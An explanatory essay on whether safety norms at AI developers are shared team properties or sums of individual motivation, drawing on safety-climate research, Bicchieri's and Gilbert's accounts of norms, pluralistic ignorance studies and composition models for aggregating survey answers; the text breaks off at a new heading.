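# Safety norms at AI developers: shared team properties or sums of individual motivation

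## The question and the terms it uses

Safety norms at an AI developer (a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta) are the rules about safety that the people working there expect one another to follow. When people say that a developer has a strong safety culture, they may mean that its teams share expectations about what a colleague does when safety and speed conflict, or only that many of its employees care a good deal about safety. Most of the vocabulary comes from organisational psychologists, who have debated a similar ambiguity since the 1970s, mostly in relation to factories, building sites and hospitals.

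A thought experiment separates the two meanings. Suppose a developer has two teams of equal size, A and B, each preparing a model for release. The members of both teams all care about safety to the same degree, and the two teams would give the same answers if asked in private how long a delay they would accept for a safety test. In Team A, everyone expects a colleague who finds a safety test unfinished on launch day to stop the launch, and everyone expects the team to support that colleague. In Team B, nobody expects either of these things. A member of B who finds the same test unfinished would like the launch to wait, but has no reason to think that anyone else would stop it or support a person who did.

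By the definition above, the teams differ in their safety norms because Team A has a rule that its members hold one another to and Team B has none. Adding up individual motivation could not reveal this difference, since the two teams have the same total, average and spread by construction. A researcher could still find it by asking each member whether the others would back a stopped launch, because what sets Team A apart is its members' beliefs about each other. The example does not show how often real teams resemble A and B, or whether A would in fact stop more launches.

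Something like Team B does occur in real workplaces. Lestari, Sunindijo and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, surveyed 311 workers, supervisors and managers on three Indonesian construction sites. They reported that the workers were concerned about safety but had only a weak sense that acting on the risks was up to them or within their power. The resemblance is partial, because the study did not compare teams and feeling powerless is not quite the same as lacking a norm.

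### Norm and commitment

A safety norm need not match anything that management has written down. Payne et al. (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, trace employees' expectations about safe behaviour to the organisation's goals and also to what supervisors and coworkers actually do, which may correspond only partly to the stated policy. Teams A and B could work under the same launch policy, word for word. (A written policy is a global property, one that a unit has whatever its members think.)

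Safety commitment is readiness to put safety ahead of speed or output, and the term can apply to a person or a team. A person's safety commitment is their own willingness to accept delay, while a team's is its readiness to let the schedule slip when it decides and acts as a team. Every member of Team B has the personal kind, but it is doubtful that the team has the collective kind. Safety researchers also use the term "management commitment" for how far workers think their managers put safety first.

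### Climate and culture

Safety climate is the shared perception among members of a unit of how much priority safety actually gets there. Judge, Mosher and Simpson, in *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*, credit the first formal definition to a 1980 study of 20 Israeli factories by the organisational psychologist Dov Zohar. He defined climate as "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environments", where "molar" means taken as a whole. Managers at the time tended to blame workers for poor safety. According to Lestari and colleagues, Zohar shifted the argument towards what management could improve.

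His questionnaire had 40 items on matters such as management's attitude to safety and whether safe conduct helped or hurt a worker's promotion and standing. Employees of the same company tended to give similar answers. *Organizational Climate and Culture*, a history of both concepts by Schneider, González-Romá and colleagues, reports that the scores were significantly related to safety inspectors' rankings of the companies' safety practices and accident prevention programmes. The correlation covered only 20 companies and was with inspectors' opinions, not accidents, but it gave later researchers a reason to treat climate as more than a record of mood.

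Later work emphasized the priority that safety actually gets. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) starts from the fact that safety competes every day with speed and cost. Employees therefore learn little from any single procedure. They infer which goals rank higher from the pattern of what happens when the goals conflict. If a supervisor tells workers to disregard certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind, the workers conclude that speed comes first, whatever the manual contains.

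Safety climates can differ within a company because supervisors have some discretion. Zohar and Luria surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 manufacturing plants and found meaningful differences between groups at the same plant. Of the groups whose climate scores were at least one standard deviation from their company's, 84.2% scored higher than the company. If AI developers resemble these plants, a single rating of a developer's safety climate would average over dissimilar teams. They may not, because much of the plants' work was routine production under detailed rules.

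Safety culture is the wider and slower-changing set of assumptions and practices behind the climate. Schneider and colleagues trace the two concepts to different disciplines. Climate research grew out of psychology and has relied almost entirely on employee surveys about what people can observe at work. Culture research came from sociology and anthropology. Its early practitioners immersed themselves in an organisation to find the values and basic assumptions that explain its behaviour, some of which its members may not be aware of holding. At an AI developer, the perception that team leads overlook unfinished tests when a launch is near would belong to the climate, whereas a belief that any delay lets a less careful rival take the lead, so familiar that nobody states it, would belong to the culture.

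Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, describe climate as the surface features of culture at a given moment, and point out that many studies of "safety culture" use questionnaires that really measure climate. Readers of a safety culture score, from an AI developer or anyone else, should therefore check the questionnaire items to see what the score measures.

### Engagement, satisfaction and some sample questions

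Two further terms, work engagement and job satisfaction, come from general research on work and do not refer to safety. Work engagement is a person's energy, dedication and absorption in their work. Job satisfaction is how favourably a person judges their job. Staff surveys often measure both, but a high score on either does not show that a team works safely. An engineer can be absorbed in shipping a model early, or content in a job where nobody checks the tests.

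The table gives one item for each term. The climate item comes from Zohar and Luria's scale; the others illustrate wording that fits each concept.

| Term | What the answer describes | Sample item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety norm | What members expect of one another | "On this team, we expect whoever finds a safety test unfinished to stop the launch." |
| Safety commitment (a person's) | The respondent's own readiness | "I would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety test." |
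| Safety commitment (a team's) | What the team is ready to do | "This team would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety test." |
| Safety climate | The priority safety really gets | "My direct supervisor refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule." |
| Safety culture | Assumptions behind the practice | "People here take it for granted that a model is unsafe until tests show otherwise." |
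| Work engagement | Energy, dedication and absorption | "My work gives me energy." |
| Job satisfaction | A judgement of the job | "All things considered, I am happy with my job." |

The culture item is the weakest of these because questionnaires measure poorly the assumptions that people do not notice they hold. Norm and climate items also overlap. Zohar (2016) lists "We have to give medications on time even during busy hours" as a *climate* item for hospital nurses, but it reads very much like a norm. The scale with such nursing-specific items predicted medication errors better than a generic climate scale did (regression coefficients of −0.70 and −0.32, respectively). Launch decisions and safety tests may also need their own items, though a result from nursing is weak evidence for that.

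### Two positions

The collective position is that a team's norms and climate belong to the team and should be studied at the team level. *Climate as a group level phenomenon* (Luria, 2019) defends this position for climate in general, arguing that the group level has advantages over the individual level in both theory and method. Applied to an AI developer, the position is that Team A has a shared property, such as a safety norm, which Team B lacks, that this property guides what members do when a launch is near, and that it is not among the members' private motives.

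On the individual position, a team score is just a convenient summary of the people on the team. A developer with many committed employees will behave safely because those employees will, and the team's norm adds nothing to the explanation. This position is more plausible than the thought experiment makes it look. Team A's members most likely formed their expectations by seeing one another act on their commitment. If committed people generally come to expect committed conduct from each other, teams like B will be rare or short-lived, and counting committed people will be an adequate measure.

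Kessler (2019), in *Are the costs worth the benefits?*, gives the individual side its best methodological support. She grants that knowing how far perceptions are shared has some value, but objects to the routine averaging of employees' answers into a group score, which in her view rests on four assumptions that researchers seldom weigh:

- Differences between individuals are random error. But the one dissenting answer on a team may come from the only person who has read the test results.
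- Everyone in the unit is in the same social situation. A senior researcher and a contractor may face very different consequences for stopping a launch.
- The unit has clear boundaries. Many engineers work with several project groups at once.
- The average means something. If half a team answers 1 and the other half 5, the mean of 3 describes nobody.

(The four assumptions are Kessler's, but the examples from AI work are not.) Her argument is about *perceptions* of the workplace, not motivation. One can accept all of it and still hold that A and B differ, if one asks their members about each other. She argues against averaging, and the claim that norms are sums of individual motivation requires much more than she argues for.

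Researchers have had terms for part of this dispute since 1974. According to Schneider and colleagues, James and Jones proposed that year to call one person's perception of the workplace "psychological climate" and to reserve "organizational climate" for the unit. They also warned against turning individual perceptions into a unit score without checking it against objective measures. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. In *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, Mazzetti, Valente and colleagues (2020) define safety climate as a shared perception. But they recruited 278 construction workers through training courses in Northern Italy and related each worker's own answers to that worker's later behaviour, so by the 1974 terms they studied psychological climate. In software, Iwaya, Babar and Rashid (2022), in *Privacy Engineering in the Wild*, usefully separate practitioners' personal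 attitudes to privacy from the privacy climate of their organisations. However, their 30 interviewees came from 29 companies, so they had almost no opportunity to check whether two people in the same company perceived the same climate.

### Three questions

Much of the disagreement comes from running three questions together.

One question is whether a norm consists of private attitudes, beliefs about other people's attitudes, or something further. The thought experiment bears only on this question. A second is how to measure a norm, which includes whom to ask, whether to word survey items with "I" or with "people here", and how much agreement to require before calling the result a property of the team. The third is whether a norm has effects of its own, so that teams with the norm behave more safely than equally motivated teams without it.

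Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A norm could be real and consist of mutual expectations even if no available questionnaire detects it. It could also be real and measurable but make no difference to conduct after accounting for individuals' commitment. And average personal commitment might predict safe conduct quite well without measuring the norm, because committed people tend to build such norms.

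The answers call for different remedies. If safe conduct depends on the number of committed people, a developer should hire more of them and try to keep them. If it depends on what teams expect, the developer could hire well for years and still end up with Team B, so it would do better to work on how leads respond when someone stops a launch. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), who apply the study of industrial disasters to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, lean towards the second view. They treat safety as a property of the whole system of people, incentives and technology, and hold that an organisation's culture shapes how its members' motivations turn into actions. They argue from past accidents and do not test the claim against individual motivation. The answer also affects what a regulator or auditor should count as evidence. A survey in which nearly all employees say they care about safety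 would reassure someone who holds the individual view, but Team B would do as well on it as Team A.

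## How a norm differs from what each member wants

An auditor who judged a team by counting its committed members could defend the method with a short argument:

1. Only individuals have beliefs and motives.
2. Whatever a team does, its members do.
3. So the members' states of mind settle what the team's norm is.
4. So the norm is the sum of the members' motivation.

Philosophers disagree about step 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* sorts theories of group belief into summative accounts, which identify a group's belief with the beliefs of its members, and non-summative accounts, which do not. But a critic can grant that only individuals have beliefs, because the argument's conclusion still fails.

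Step 2 is also acceptable. When a team delays a launch, one member asks for the delay, another approves it and the rest go along. The team does nothing beyond these individual actions. An engineer's request delays the launch only if her colleagues treat it as binding, but treating it as binding is also something individuals do.

Step 3 is plausible if "states of mind" includes members' beliefs about each other, because Teams A and B differed only in those beliefs.

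Step 4 does not follow. It replaces "states of mind" with "motivation", which leaves out the beliefs about other people that made step 3 plausible. It also assumes that anything that depends entirely on a set of things must be their sum. The area of a rectangle, for example, depends entirely on the lengths of its sides, but it is not their sum.

A norm can depend on individuals without being the sum of their motivations. Suppose that each of five engineers would back stopping a launch if, and only if, she expected at least three of the others to back it too. If all five expect that support, they all back the stop, and if all five expect no support, nobody does. In both cases their expectation proves correct and their preferences are the same.

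Suppose we replace the engineers on the team that expects no support, one at a time, with people who would back a stop whatever anyone else did, and that everyone can see who backs it. The first two replacements each add one backer. The third brings the total from two to five, because the two remaining engineers now see three backers and join them. If the team's support were just the sum of individual motivation, each replacement would have added the same amount.

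Everything in this example still happens in individual heads, as a defender of the argument could point out, but that only supports step 3. The collective position can accept that norms depend on individuals and still deny that a norm is the sum of what those individuals privately want. The thresholds in the example are also invented, and in a real team whose members cared little about each other's support, the norm might be close to a simple sum.

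### Bicchieri: preferences that depend on expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has worked out in detail which beliefs about others a norm involves. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she imagines a culture in which many people personally condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. Bicchieri thinks we probably can't predict whether someone who condemns corruption will pay a bribe when he has the chance, unless we also know something about the situation and how he interprets it.

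On her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know the rule and prefer to follow it on condition that they have certain expectations of others. For an engineer who finds a safety test unfinished on launch day, the parts of the definition work as follows:

- Contingency: she knows that the team has a rule about stopping launches and that it applies here. If she thinks the rule covers only major releases and this is a minor update, it will not guide her.
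- Empirical expectations: she believes that enough of her teammates follow the rule, normally because she has seen them do it.
- Normative expectations: she believes that enough of them think she ought to follow it. Some people also need to believe that teammates may criticise them for signing off or praise them for stopping.
- Conditional preference: she prefers to stop the launch if she has both kinds of expectation, and would not want to stop it if she lacked either.

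Bicchieri distinguishes whether a norm exists from whether people follow it. Suppose managers overruled the last three engineers who stopped a launch. The team's members might all still be willing to stop the next one if they expected the others to do the same, but they no longer expect that. By her definition the norm exists, because enough people have the conditional preference, but the team does not follow it. Under the stricter definition, a safety norm is a rule that members expect one another to follow, so this team has lost its norm but might recover it quickly.

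Bicchieri restricts social norms to situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. Her standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which fits a launch fairly well. Suppose two engineers each have an unfinished test and must either hold the launch or sign off. The table uses her payoffs, and the first number in each cell is the row engineer's.

| | The other engineer holds | The other engineer signs off |
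| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Sign off | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

An engineer who cares only about these payoffs will sign off, since that gets her more whether the other holds (4 rather than 3) or signs off (1 rather than 0). Two such engineers both sign off and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding. An engineer who follows a norm of holding most prefers that both hold, but prefers both signing off to holding alone. Her best choice is therefore to do whatever she expects the other to do. As Bicchieri puts it, the norm has transformed the dilemma into a coordination game, in which both players may hold or both may sign off, depending on what they expect.

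One way to tell whether a person is following a norm or acting on personal conviction is to ask what they would do if other people behaved differently. Bicchieri asks whether someone who normally tells the truth would continue to do so on learning that other people systematically lie. The equivalent question here is "Would you stop the launch if you thought that nobody else would, and that nobody expected you to?" An engineer who sincerely answers yes is acting on her own moral rule. If everyone on the team would answer yes, the team has no social norm in Bicchieri's sense, but it will stop the launch every time, and counting committed people will predict its conduct very well. Her account matters most for people who would stop a launch only if they had backing.

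The definition is hard to apply exactly. Bicchieri does not fix how many people are "enough", and she expects individuals to have different thresholds. She also presents the definition as a rational reconstruction, not as a description of how people deliberate, since people often follow norms automatically. Engineers may therefore be following a norm even if they do not mention expectations when they explain what they did.

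Researchers also can't rely on counting stopped launches to detect a norm. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who had norms of sharing and returning favours. According to Turnbull, they repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help that they would then have to return. Engineers who expected to have to stop a launch if a test was unfinished might similarly avoid checking the test's status. The norm would then affect their behaviour without stopping any launches.

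### Gilbert: commitments that nobody can leave alone

Suppose a team lead proposes at a planning meeting that nobody sign off until the tests are complete, and everyone agrees aloud. For Bicchieri, the meeting matters because of the expectations it creates. Margaret Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, would hold that it also creates an obligation that the members have *together*. A joint commitment is one that two or more people impose on themselves as a unit. It forms when each of them openly expresses readiness to enter it and all of them know the others have done so.

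An engineer who privately decides to wait for the tests can change her mind, but if she and her colleagues have jointly committed to waiting, by default only the parties together can cancel the commitment. Each party also has the standing to demand that the others keep to it and to rebuke them if they do not. A junior engineer could therefore legitimately object when a senior colleague is about to sign off early, even if she privately thought the tests were pointless.

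Gilbert calls people who have a joint commitment a "plural subject", but denies that this implies a new centre of consciousness. Her critics instead appeal to Ockham's razor, arguing that individuals' beliefs and intentions already explain a great deal, so social theorists should not add a further kind of commitment unless they need it.

Gilbert replies that the addition is small, because if one person can bind themselves by making a decision, it is not mysterious that several people can bind themselves by making one together. She also replies that something has to explain the standing to demand and rebuke. Anyone who makes an agreement acquires this standing, whatever the agreement is about, and she argues that a joint commitment is its most plausible source.

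The second reply works best for explicit agreements, the only case Gilbert argues in any detail in the paper. Many norms at work develop without a proposal or a reply, as newcomers copy what they see. In such a team, it is less clear that anyone has expressed readiness for anything.

The objection is also stronger if the aim is to predict conduct. Suppose the members of two teams all remember agreeing to wait for the tests, but one team never had that meeting. On Gilbert's account, only the team that did meet has made a joint commitment, so members' present states of mind do not fully determine whether a commitment exists, and step 3 needs an exception. Yet both teams would presumably behave alike, and no survey of current beliefs could distinguish them. To predict who stops a launch, it seems enough to know whether members *believe* that they may hold each other to the rule. Gilbert's account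 is more useful for deciding whether a colleague who signs off early has wronged the others.

Townsend's *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* reports wide agreement that her related account of collective belief describes an important social phenomenon, though not all of the account is widely accepted.

### What people do and what they approve of

Social psychologists distinguish two kinds of norm, and the distinction applies under both accounts. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, define descriptive norms by what people do and injunctive norms by what people approve or disapprove of. If engineers on a team usually sign off with tests unfinished, that is the team's descriptive norm. If they would disapprove of a colleague who did so, the team's injunctive norm is against it. A new member who sees the sign-offs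 but hears the disapproval has to decide which to follow.

(Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly, for patterns such as fashions that people follow because they want to do as others do. Her social norms combine an expectation about what others do with an expectation about what they think one ought to do.)

People can be wrong about either kind of norm. An engineer may overestimate how often her colleagues skip tests, how much they approve of skipping them, or both. Her beliefs will presumably guide her even when they are mistaken, so a researcher needs to ask about both her own attitude and what she thinks other people's attitudes are.

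### When private attitudes and the norm come apart

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. Bicchieri mentions a study of Oregon landlords in the early 1970s. All those interviewed were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only 50% of other landlords would be.

The best-known studies concern drinking at Princeton University. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller sampled students from all four years and compared how comfortable they were with drinking on campus with how comfortable they thought others were. According to Schroeder and Prentice's summary, the students rated themselves as less comfortable than both their friends and the average student. They also overestimated how uniform other students' views were. Over time, male students shifted their own attitudes towards the position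 they wrongly attributed to the average student. In a separate study, students of both sexes who believed their views differed from the norm showed signs of alienation from the university.

A 1986 study by Perkins and Berkowitz, which Schroeder and Prentice also describe, shows how large the gap can be. Students chose which of five statements about drinking represented their own view and which represented the general campus attitude. Fewer than 20% chose one of the two most permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% did for the campus.

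Schroeder and Prentice then tested whether telling students about the misperception would change how much they drank. In their first week of classes, 452 new Princeton students watched a short video and had a 20-minute discussion with others from their residential groups. Some groups discussed pluralistic ignorance and the others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Before the discussions, the students who were later followed up answered Prentice and Miller's comfort questions on a scale from 1 to 11, rating their own comfort at 6.98 on average and the average student's at 7.76. Four to six months later, the 66 who had discussed pluralistic ignorance reported 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the 77 who had discussed responsible decisions.

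This seems to be good evidence that beliefs about other people affect conduct, though the study has several weaknesses. Fewer than a third of the original students took part in the follow-up, and they reported their own drinking. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = .05). The researchers assigned whole residential groups to a type of discussion but analysed the students as independent individuals, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is. Every group had a discussion, so the difference might have arisen because the talk about individual decisions raised drinking.

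The explanation is also uncertain. The students who learned about pluralistic ignorance did not lower their estimate of the average student's comfort with drinking any more than the others did, though one would expect them to. Schroeder and Prentice conclude that the discussion instead weakened the social pressure to conform, based on a statistical interaction with students' fear of negative evaluation that was only just significant. Private attitudes also explained a good deal, even though the study was designed to reveal the influence of norms. In the same analysis, the strongest predictor of drinking was the student's *own* comfort with it (standardised coefficient 0.60).

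Evidence from other campuses does not settle whether correcting people's perceptions of each other's attitudes changes their behaviour. *Social Norms and the Prevention of Alcohol Misuse in Collegiate Contexts* (2002), a favourable review, reports substantial positive effects in several pilot studies and campus experiments, but the wider evidence ranges from mixed results to no effect. There is much stronger evidence that people misjudge each other's attitudes than that correcting these misjudgments changes what they do.

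Pluralistic ignorance could make a launch team act less safely than its members would like. Each engineer might privately want to wait for a test but believe that the others want to ship, and take their silence as confirmation. This is a more specific problem than Team B's, because the members of Team B lack a rule but may be right about how much their colleagues care.

The error can also make conduct safer than the members' attitudes. Bicchieri describes how women may all wear a veil that most of them dislike, because each thinks the others wear it out of religious conviction. Similarly, engineers who privately regard a safety test as a formality might all wait for it because each thinks the others take it seriously. The team would score low on a survey of personal commitment, even though it would delay launches until the test was done. Its norm might not last once people began to say what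 they thought.

### Measuring norms and attitudes separately at work

Workplace safety differs from student drinking in that supervisors have authority and there are written rules. Fugas, Melia and Silva (2011), in *The "is" and the "ought"*, surveyed 132 workers at a passenger transport company twice. They asked about descriptive and injunctive safety norms, separately for supervisors and coworkers. They also distinguished compliance with safety rules and procedures from proactive safety behaviour, which goes beyond what the rules require.

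Workers who saw their coworkers behaving safely tended to report more proactive safety behaviour later. The strength of this link varied with how much members of a work group agreed about what their supervisor approved of. At an AI developer, stopping a launch would count as compliance if a written policy required it, and as proactive behaviour if the policy left the decision to the engineer. If the result carried over, coworkers' behaviour would matter most when the decision was left to the engineer.

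The questionnaire comes from a doctoral project. In *Percepções sobre as Normas Emergentes e Comportamentos de Segurança* ("Perceptions of emergent norms and safety behaviours"), Fugas (2010) tested whether workers distinguish the four norms or just have one general impression of how safe their workplace is. A model with a single factor fitted the answers badly, with an RMSEA (an error index) of .24, where values below about .08 are acceptable. A model with four related factors fitted well, with an RMSEA of .07.

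She also compared the norm scales with Zohar and Luria's measure of safety climate. The scale for what supervisors *do* correlated most strongly with climate (.64), and her test could not separate the two. The scales for coworkers' norms correlated less strongly. This suggests that a climate survey may mostly record how supervisors behave and miss part of what coworkers expect of each other.

*Another look on safety climate and safety behavior* (2012), from the same project, reports a study of 356 workers at a transport organisation. The study measured workers' attitudes to safety, their sense of control over it and the norms they perceived, and examined which of these linked safety climate to behaviour. Supervisors' injunctive norms and workers' sense of control linked climate to compliance. Attitudes did not, although they should have if perceived norms were just another name for personal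 commitment. A different combination of individual and social factors explained proactive behaviour.

These findings show that workers can report a norm separately from their own attitude, but not that the norm caused the behaviour. The studies relied largely on workers' accounts of their own conduct, although Fugas found support for the behaviour measure in groups' accident records and lost working days. A careful worker may also assume that his coworkers are careful, in which case his own habits would produce both his report of the norm and his report of his own conduct. One worker's perception of a norm is one person's belief, so a researcher has to compare the answers of people who work together to find out whether a team shares it.

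## How a team property is built from individual answers

Suppose a researcher has questionnaire answers from everyone on a launch team and wants to give the team a single score for safety commitment. She could average the answers, average them only if they are similar, or score the team on how similar they are. These procedures measure different things, so she needs a reason for choosing one. Organisational psychologists use the term "composition model" for a stated rule that turns individual answers into a team-level quantity. Many researchers use the five models listed in Chan (1998), *Functional Relations Among Constructs in the Same Content Domain at Different Levels*. Chan warned that without explicit rules, researchers could end up with many names for team properties that explain nothing new.

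The right rule depends on what kind of property the team is supposed to have, and psychologists distinguish three kinds.

### Global, shared and configural properties

Kozlowski and Klein (2000), in *A multilevel approach to theory and research in organizations*, classify a unit's properties by where they originate and how they form. Schneider and colleagues credit the book containing this chapter with bringing organizational climate researchers to some agreement on these questions.

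A global property originates in the unit itself, not in its members' attitudes or experiences. The number of people on a launch team is a global property, and so is a written rule that no model ships until a listed set of tests is complete. If members disagree about the size of their team, at least one of them is wrong. A researcher can measure a global property by asking one well-informed person or checking the relevant document. In *From Micro to Meso*, a shorter article from the same year, Klein and Kozlowski point out that a customer service team keeps its function even if all its members leave. A written launch rule would also remain, though the new members might not follow it.

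A shared property originates in the members and exists because they have come to hold the same perception or expectation. Kozlowski and Klein count group norms as shared properties, along with organisational climate and collective efficacy (members' belief in what the group can do). Team A's norm is an example. A researcher has to ask members individually and check that they agree before treating their average answer as a fact about the team. Kozlowski and Klein advise against relying on one informant, such as a supervisor or chief executive, because no one person knows how everyone else interprets the workplace. A chief executive is therefore a poor source on whether staff expect one another to put safety first.

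A configural property is a pattern of differences among members. Suppose one person on a review team understands biological misuse, another understands cyberattacks and a third knows how customers will use the model. The team covers all three areas although no single member does, and averaging their expertise would hide this.

Kozlowski and Klein also describe cases in which one member determines the result for everyone, such as the slowest climber on a mountaineering team or the lone juror who prevents a verdict. Average commitment would likewise be the wrong figure for a launch team if any one engineer can decide the outcome. What the team does may depend on its most committed member if any engineer can stop a launch, or on its least committed member if any engineer can approve one alone.

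Two teams may both reliably stop unsafe launches, one because everyone on the team expects it to and the other because it has one stubborn reviewer. A survey designed to find a shared norm would miss the second team's reliance on that reviewer.

### How members converge

Kozlowski and Klein hold that anyone who claims that a property is shared should explain how the members came to share it. They name several processes that can produce convergence. The examples from AI work are illustrations:

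- Attraction: people who care about safety apply to a developer with a reputation for it.
- Selection: interviewers favour candidates who talk about risk as the current staff do.
- Attrition: engineers who find the delays pointless leave.
- Socialisation: a new engineer learns in her first weeks what her colleagues do about an unfinished test.
- Interaction: after someone stops a launch, team members compare their views of what happened, and the views grow more alike.
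- Leadership: the team lead describes the delay as good judgement or as bad planning, and the members adopt that reading.

Attraction, selection and attrition change who is on the team. They could produce ten equally committed engineers who do not know what to expect of one another, so agreement that comes from hiring is weak evidence of a norm. Socialisation, interaction and leadership can change what members believe about their colleagues, so they are more likely to explain how Team A acquired its rule.

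The way a company organises its work affects which employees come to share views. People interact most with those whose tasks connect with their own, as professors do with the students who work on their research. Informal contact can also produce shared views. Kozlowski and Klein cite a 1990 study in which people from different units who met informally developed a shared conception of their organisation's culture. A safety norm at an AI developer might therefore be shared more among people who work on the same projects or are friends than among people in the same formal unit.

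None of these processes guarantees convergence. A company may deliberately hire people with different strengths, and discussion can polarise a team. Convergence also takes time, so Kozlowski and Klein consider newly formed groups unsuitable for testing the effects of shared norms. If a developer assembled a team a month before a launch, a survey might find no norm because the members had not yet seen how their colleagues behaved under pressure.

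### Five ways to combine the answers

The table applies Chan's five models to safety commitment. He illustrates them mainly with organisational climate, so the items are not his.

| Model | Item | Rule for combining answers | Evidence required | What the result means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | "I would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety test." | Average them, however much they differ | The average predicts what it should, such as completed tests | How committed members are on average |
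| Direct consensus | The same "I" item | Average them if members agree | Agreement within the team, and an average that predicts what it should | How committed members are, given that they are alike |
| Referent-shift consensus | "This team would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety test." | Average them if members agree | The same as for direct consensus | How committed members jointly believe the team to be |
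| Dispersion | Either item | Calculate their spread | No separate clusters of answers, and a spread that predicts what it should | How far members differ, whatever their average |
| Process | Either item, asked repeatedly | No fixed formula; match each part of an individual process to a part of a team process | Each process relates to other variables as the theory predicts | How commitment develops |

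### Averages with and without agreement

In an additive model, differences among members don't affect the team's score, so a team split evenly between 1 and 5 gets the same score as one where everyone answers 3. This model suits the view that safety norms are sums of individual motivation.

A researcher can average individual answers and still believe that the property belongs to the organisation. Glick (1985), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Organizational and Psychological Climate*, argued that theories of organisational climate should be about organisations, and theories of psychological climate about individuals. According to Chan, Glick holds that every organisation has a climate that is high or low on various dimensions, however much its members disagree. On this view, disagreement reflects random error and bias in individual answers, so it indicates how accurately the researcher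 has measured the climate, not whether one exists.

On this view, employees' answers are separate measurements of the same team property. The property exists even if the answers differ, and their average is probably a better estimate of it than any single answer.

Chan replies that the right model depends on how the researcher defines climate. If the definition includes agreement among members, their differences matter in their own right, and an additive model is inappropriate. The psychologist Lawrence James defined climate this way. According to Schneider and colleagues, he and his coauthors held that climate perceptions belong to individuals and that a higher-level climate exists only when people share them.

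Glick can keep his own definition despite this reply, but it is a stronger objection to using an additive model for safety norms, because a norm is by definition something that members expect of one another. If half a team expects a colleague to stop the launch and the other half expects her to approve it, it would be odd to say that the team has a norm of medium strength.

The thermometer comparison also suits some questions better than others. Whether the team usually finishes its tests before a launch is a matter of fact, so members who disagree about it cannot all be right. But if one engineer would rather miss a deadline than skip a test and another would not, both may be answering accurately, because each is reporting a personal preference and not measuring something they share.

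In a direct consensus model, the researcher asks the same "I" question but averages the answers only if they are similar enough. Researchers usually measure this similarity with an index such as rwg, which compares the spread of the answers with that of random answers. Chan describes direct consensus as probably the most familiar and popular model. The team-level concept has the same content as the individual one, but members must share it.

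A team can share a level of commitment without sharing a norm. Teams A and B would both pass any test of agreement on the "I" item and get the same score, though only A has a norm. Chan notes that researchers can apply direct consensus to almost any individual attribute, including cognitive ability and personality, as long as they have a theory of what the shared attribute means.

Researchers disagree about whether agreement within a team is enough to justify treating its average as a team score. Jennifer George and Lawrence James argued in 1993 that it is, whether or not teams differ from one another. Chan accepts agreement as the right criterion for averaging in a direct consensus model, but thinks a lack of differences between teams casts doubt on the supposed team property. If departments within an organisation all score alike while organisations differ, he takes this as evidence for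 an organisational climate, not departmental ones. Similarly, if every team at one AI developer gave high scores and every team at another gave low ones, the property would seem to belong to the companies.

### Asking about the team instead of oneself

The referent of a survey item is whoever the item is about. In a referent-shift model, the researcher keeps the content of the question but changes its referent from the respondent to the team. She then checks whether members agree about the team and averages their answers if they do.

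Chan's main example outside climate research is efficacy, a person's confidence that they can perform a task successfully. An item for self-efficacy is "I am confident that I can perform this task," and the corresponding item about the team is "I am confident that my team can perform this task." Both items measure one person's beliefs, but about different things, so a team member can score high on either and low on the other.

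Klein and Kozlowski illustrate the difference with an orchestra whose members may all be skilled musicians and still sound terrible together. Suppose every player rates their confidence in their own playing at 5 out of 5 and their confidence in the orchestra at 2. The "I" answers average 5 with perfect agreement, but they still measure the players' confidence in themselves. Averaging answers does not change what the question was about, however many players there are. To measure the players' confidence in the orchestra, the researcher has to ask them about the orchestra.

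The same applies to safety commitment, so a researcher needs items about the team to tell Team A from Team B.

A gap between the average of members' answers about themselves and the average of their answers about the team can arise in different ways. A launch team could consist of committed people who correctly predict that the team will give way under pressure, or it could be in a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which members underestimate their colleagues' commitment. An item about what the team would do can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher should ask about colleagues' *preferences* ("Most people on this team would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety test") and compare the answers with what those colleagues say about themselves.

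A referent-shift item does not automatically measure a norm. Members might agree that the team would miss a deadline to finish a safety test because their lead always insists on it, even if they expect nothing of each other. To measure the norm, the item has to mention the expectation ("On this team, we expect...").

As early as 1975, the organisational climate researcher Benjamin Schneider recommended matching the wording of survey questions to the level they measure. He thought surveys of organisational climate should ask about the organisation or its management, while surveys of individual experience should ask about "my supervisor" or "my pay".

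Some evidence suggests that wording affects the answers. Kozlowski and Klein report a 1998 study by Klein and three colleagues that compared items such as "My work here is rewarding" with ones such as "Employees' work here is rewarding". The items about employees in general produced less variation within groups and more between them, as one would expect if respondents were describing something they had in common. But many climate researchers have found substantial agreement using items about the respondent. Kozlowski and Klein suggest that wording may matter less when the content already concerns the wider workplace, such as its reward system, than when it concerns a person's own job. They recommend unit-level wording for shared properties where possible, but consider the evidence too thin to make this a firm rule. These findings about agreement don't show which wording better predicts safe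 conduct.

### Spread and subgroups

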